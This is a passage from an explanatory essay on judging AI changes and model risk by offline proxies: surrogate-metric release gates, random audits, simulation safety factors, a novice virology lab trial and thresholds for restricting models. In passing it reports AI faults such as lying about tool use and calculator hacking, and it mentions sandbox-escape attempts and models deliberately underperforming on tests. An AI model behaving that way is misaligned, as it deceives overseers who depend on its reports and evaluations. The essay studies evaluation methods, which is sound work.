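and the standard deviation around this prediction is √(0.3² − 0.465²/5) ≈ 0.216.

If a change gains 2 points offline, its predicted live gain is about 0.189 points, or 0.88 standard deviations above zero. With normally distributed effects, the chance of no real benefit is about 19%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the prediction has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, or 0.356 points. The offline gain must then be at least

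0.5 + (0.356 − 0.05)/0.093 ≈ 3.8 points.

At this limit, the team would ship about 7% of its changes and drop 2.5% without a live test, and run A/B tests on the other 90%. The offline score would replace few live tests even though it is a fairly good predictor.

In practice, the team has to estimate all these figures from past launches. In simulations with 200 past launches, the share of shipped changes with no benefit averaged 3% but exceeded the 5% limit in 13% of the simulated histories. Random error in past measurements can also hide a useful relationship. In the running example, the team would estimate a squared correlation of 0.24 instead of 0.6 if it didn't correct for this error.

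An automated judge can make a better version look worse if it is biased against that version's style. In Schultzberg's example, the judge normally recognises 90% of good replies, but only 87% of those written in the new version's style. This turns a real gain of 2 points into an apparent loss of 0.25 points. Testing more replies makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

Teams also shouldn't pool data from different kinds of change when checking whether a proxy predicts the real test. If model upgrades usually produce large gains on both measures and wording changes produce small ones, the pooled data can show a strong relationship even when the two measures are unrelated within each group. For the same reason, a benchmark that correctly ranks very different models may be useless for judging a small change to one of them.

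### The 183 headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested competing headlines on its readers. A language model rated how clearly each headline described its article, and the live outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Across 183 headline changes, the squared correlation between the effect on the rating and the effect on the click rate was only 0.023. At a 10% risk limit, the method would have approved a new headline without a live test only if its rating rose by 134 points. That was impossible on a 100-point scale, so all 183 changes still needed live tests.

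The gate was right to ship nothing on the Upworthy data, since a clear headline isn't necessarily one that people click. But this was an easy case, and Upworthy is the only real data set in the paper. The paper therefore doesn't show, on real data, whether the gate keeps to its risk limit when it does ship something.

### Why audits have to continue

Once a team starts using the gate, only changes with mid-range offline scores get an A/B test, so the team stops learning how the high-scoring changes it ships without a test affect customers. If developers find ways to raise the score without helping customers, the largest offline gains may no longer predict any real benefit, yet the remaining A/B test results could look much the same as before.

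The remedy is to randomly pick some of the changes that pass the gate and A/B test them anyway. The choice has to be random, because a team that audits only the changes it doubts won't find out how often its confident decisions are wrong. These audits don't have to delay a launch, since the company can keep a small share of users on the old version while everyone else gets the new one.

Schultzberg simulated a company whose large offline gains stopped helping users. Without audits, 31% of the changes it shipped had no benefit or did harm, although the limit was 10%. Monitoring the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations. Auditing 40% of shipped changes detected it in 96%, typically after three or four rounds of releases. Auditing that many changes still requires many of the experiments that the gate was meant to avoid, but auditing fewer would take longer to reveal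 the problem.

Drug regulators have used a similar safeguard. The FDA approved the heart failure drug flosequinan because it helped some patients exercise, on condition that a trial measured its effect on deaths. According to Fleming and DeMets, the trial found a 43% higher risk of death, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug. Patients who took it in the meantime were exposed to that risk because the approval had relied on exercise as a surrogate. OpenAI's comparison of its replay forecasts with real use after release is also a kind of audit, so it mattered that the company couldn't do one for GPT-5.5.

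### Rare, catastrophic harms

The method works best when a company makes many similar changes and can measure the effect of each. Neither condition holds for catastrophic harm. Suppose a serious harm occurs once in a million conversations and a change doubles the rate. An A/B test would need more than 20 million conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The company would have to repeat this for perhaps 200 changes to learn whether its offline test predicts such increases. If the harm has never happened, the company has no data for estimating how offline results relate to it.

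Baker and Kramer note that medical researchers, too, rarely have enough past trials to predict a new treatment's effect this way, and that the predictions can be very imprecise when they do.

Another difficulty is that the rule limits how often a change fails to help, but not how much damage it does. A support team can accept a 5% chance that a new prompt resolves slightly fewer requests. A 5% chance of helping someone make a weapon is much more serious, but the rule would set the same limit for both.

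The gate also depends on the next change resembling earlier ones. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, a fifth of the changes belonged to a group, unknown to the team, in which the offline score predicted the real result poorly. The team's estimate of the overall correlation was still about right, but 26% of the changes it shipped had no benefit or did harm, against a limit of 10%. A model with a new ability could easily belong to such a group.

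Audits don't solve this problem, because nobody should randomly release a model that might cause a catastrophe. Developers can instead study a more frequent warning sign, such as attempts to leave a sandbox. But that is another surrogate, so they would need evidence that reducing it also reduces the risk of catastrophe. For these harms, trial-level surrogacy is more useful as a standard for explaining why a test score isn't enough than as a method anyone can apply.

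### Multiplying by a safety factor

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) suggests a simpler correction for groups of AI agents that work together inside a company. If the failure rate in simulation is *p*, testers plan for a real rate of *p* × *n*, where *n* is a safety factor. They choose a small factor for a well-validated simulation of a simple setting and a larger one for a complex setting.

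This is better than taking the simulated rate at face value, and it makes testers state how far they trust the simulation. However, Reid and colleagues give neither values for *n* nor a method for calculating it. A bridge engineer can base a safety factor on measurements of how much steel varies in strength. An AI developer needs equivalent measurements, which means comparing simulated and real failure rates for similar systems.

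Suppose a developer has 19 such comparisons and calculates the ratio of the real rate to the simulated rate in each. If the new system is drawn at random from the same population as the other 19, there is a one in 20 chance that its ratio will be the largest of the 20. The developer can therefore use the largest past ratio as a safety factor, multiplying the new system's simulated rate by it to get an upper bound on the real rate with 95% confidence. For 99.9% confidence, the developer would need 999 comparisons.

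OpenAI's replay forecasts show how large the factor might have to be. A factor of 4 would have covered five of the six GPT-5.4 faults in the earlier table, but the sixth, calculator hacking, needed a factor of 21. Applying 21 to all six would have raised the forecast for lying about tools from about 0.2% of replies, which was almost exactly right, to more than 4%.

A safety factor also has no effect on an observed failure rate of zero. If 3,000 simulated runs produce no failures, testers should instead multiply the upper bound on the failure rate, 0.1%, so a factor of 10 would give 1%. Even this doesn't help if the simulation leaves out the cause of the failure. Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately provoking rare failures instead of repeating ordinary runs. They also point out that a small change to an agent's instructions effectively creates a different agent, which may need a different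 factor.

### Written virology tests and a laboratory trial

Leading language models have outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, including in virology. This raised the concern that they could help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI classifies a model as "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In July 2025, it treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

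Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such models help novices in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt tasks that represent skills with both beneficial and dangerous uses. One group could use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other group had only the internet.

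Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. People with models got further through the intermediate steps, and a later analysis of all the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

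The models were clearly less useful to these participants than the written tests had suggested. Experts had predicted that 27% of people with models would succeed, compared with 12% of those without. Part of the reason may be that specialists write the test questions, while novices don't know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show people what to do with their hands. Similarly, the medical chatbots in Bean's experiment could identify the right condition but didn't help untrained people identify it.

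But the trial doesn't show that the models were safe. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubled success rate would need roughly 250 people in each group. Hong and colleagues also caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The participants worked alone for four hours a day, after only four hours of training in using language models. Those with access sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture for analysis. A determined group with newer models might do much better. However, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

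The trial is therefore also a proxy, though a much better one than a written test. It gives OpenAI good reason to doubt that a high test score means a large benefit to novices, but not enough reason to remove its safeguards.

### Does caution need less proof than clearance?

Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *L* the loss from releasing a dangerous model without restrictions, and *C* the cost of restricting a safe one. Restricting the model is the better choice if *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or

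*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

If releasing a dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as restricting a safe one, a developer should restrict any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. Evidence that leaves the chance at 5% is enough to justify restricting the model, although it is far from proof of danger. To clear the model, the developer needs evidence that the chance is below 1%.

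Uncertainty about the test's accuracy also makes it harder to clear a model. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous and a test wrongly flags 20% of the safe ones. The developer believes the test catches 90% of the dangerous models, but it may catch only half.

| Share of dangerous models caught | Dangerous among flagged models | Dangerous among models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 of 214 (8.4%) | 2 of 786 (0.3%) |
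| 50% | 10 of 206 (4.9%) | 10 of 794 (1.3%) |

In both cases, the developer should restrict the flagged models. But passing shows that a model is below the 1% limit only if the test is as good as the developer believes. The developer can therefore use a weak proxy to decide which models to restrict, even when it isn't reliable enough to clear the rest.

A reassuring proxy result is sometimes stronger evidence than a worrying one. A model that can't answer written questions about laboratory work probably can't guide a novice through it, unless it is deliberately underperforming. A low score on a virology test would therefore have been fairly good evidence for clearance. A high score only removes that reassurance, because the model may know the answers and still be little help in the lab. The best defence of OpenAI's precautionary classification is that the company could no longer rule out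 the danger and didn't claim to have proved it.

Developers can build the same asymmetry into a release gate. Schultzberg uses one risk limit for both shipping and killing a change, but the mathematics also works with two different limits. If the support team accepted a 1% risk when shipping and a 20% risk when killing, it would ship changes that gained at least 5.4 points offline and kill those that lost at least 2.

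### The cost of false alarms

The best argument for acting on weak proxies is that better evidence can arrive too late. During the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model, and the results came out six months after the trial ended. A developer that waited for them would have released several models in the meantime. It can lift an unnecessary restriction, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

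However, most alarms from a weak test will be false. In the first row of the table, 196 of the 214 flagged models are safe. Restricting all 214 is worthwhile if a dangerous release does 99 times as much harm as a needless restriction, because it prevents 18 dangerous releases. If a dangerous release does only five times as much harm, the restrictions do more harm than they prevent. The decision therefore depends on an estimate of these harms, which is often even less certain than the test.

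False alarms often harm people other than those who raise them. A filter meant to stop weapon makers can also block a student who wants to understand a vaccine. Withholding a system can also lead to deaths if the existing alternative is dangerous, as human driving is. Staff who see too many false alarms may start to ignore them, like nurses who get 38 false alerts a shift.

The warning about the heart drugs may also have been a false alarm for some patients. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts that the trial justified a strong warning for patients like those it studied. But it argues that doctors then avoided flecainide in people with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence that the drug would harm them. Some of those people may have missed a useful treatment.

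Developers can limit these drawbacks by restricting only the dangerous use and deciding in advance what evidence would end the restriction. In biology, a company could keep its filters on detailed laboratory help while leaving general teaching alone. It could then fund a larger trial with current models and state beforehand how large an increase in novices' success rate it would tolerate. Without that commitment, the company has little reason to pay for the trial, and a temporary restriction can last indefinitely.
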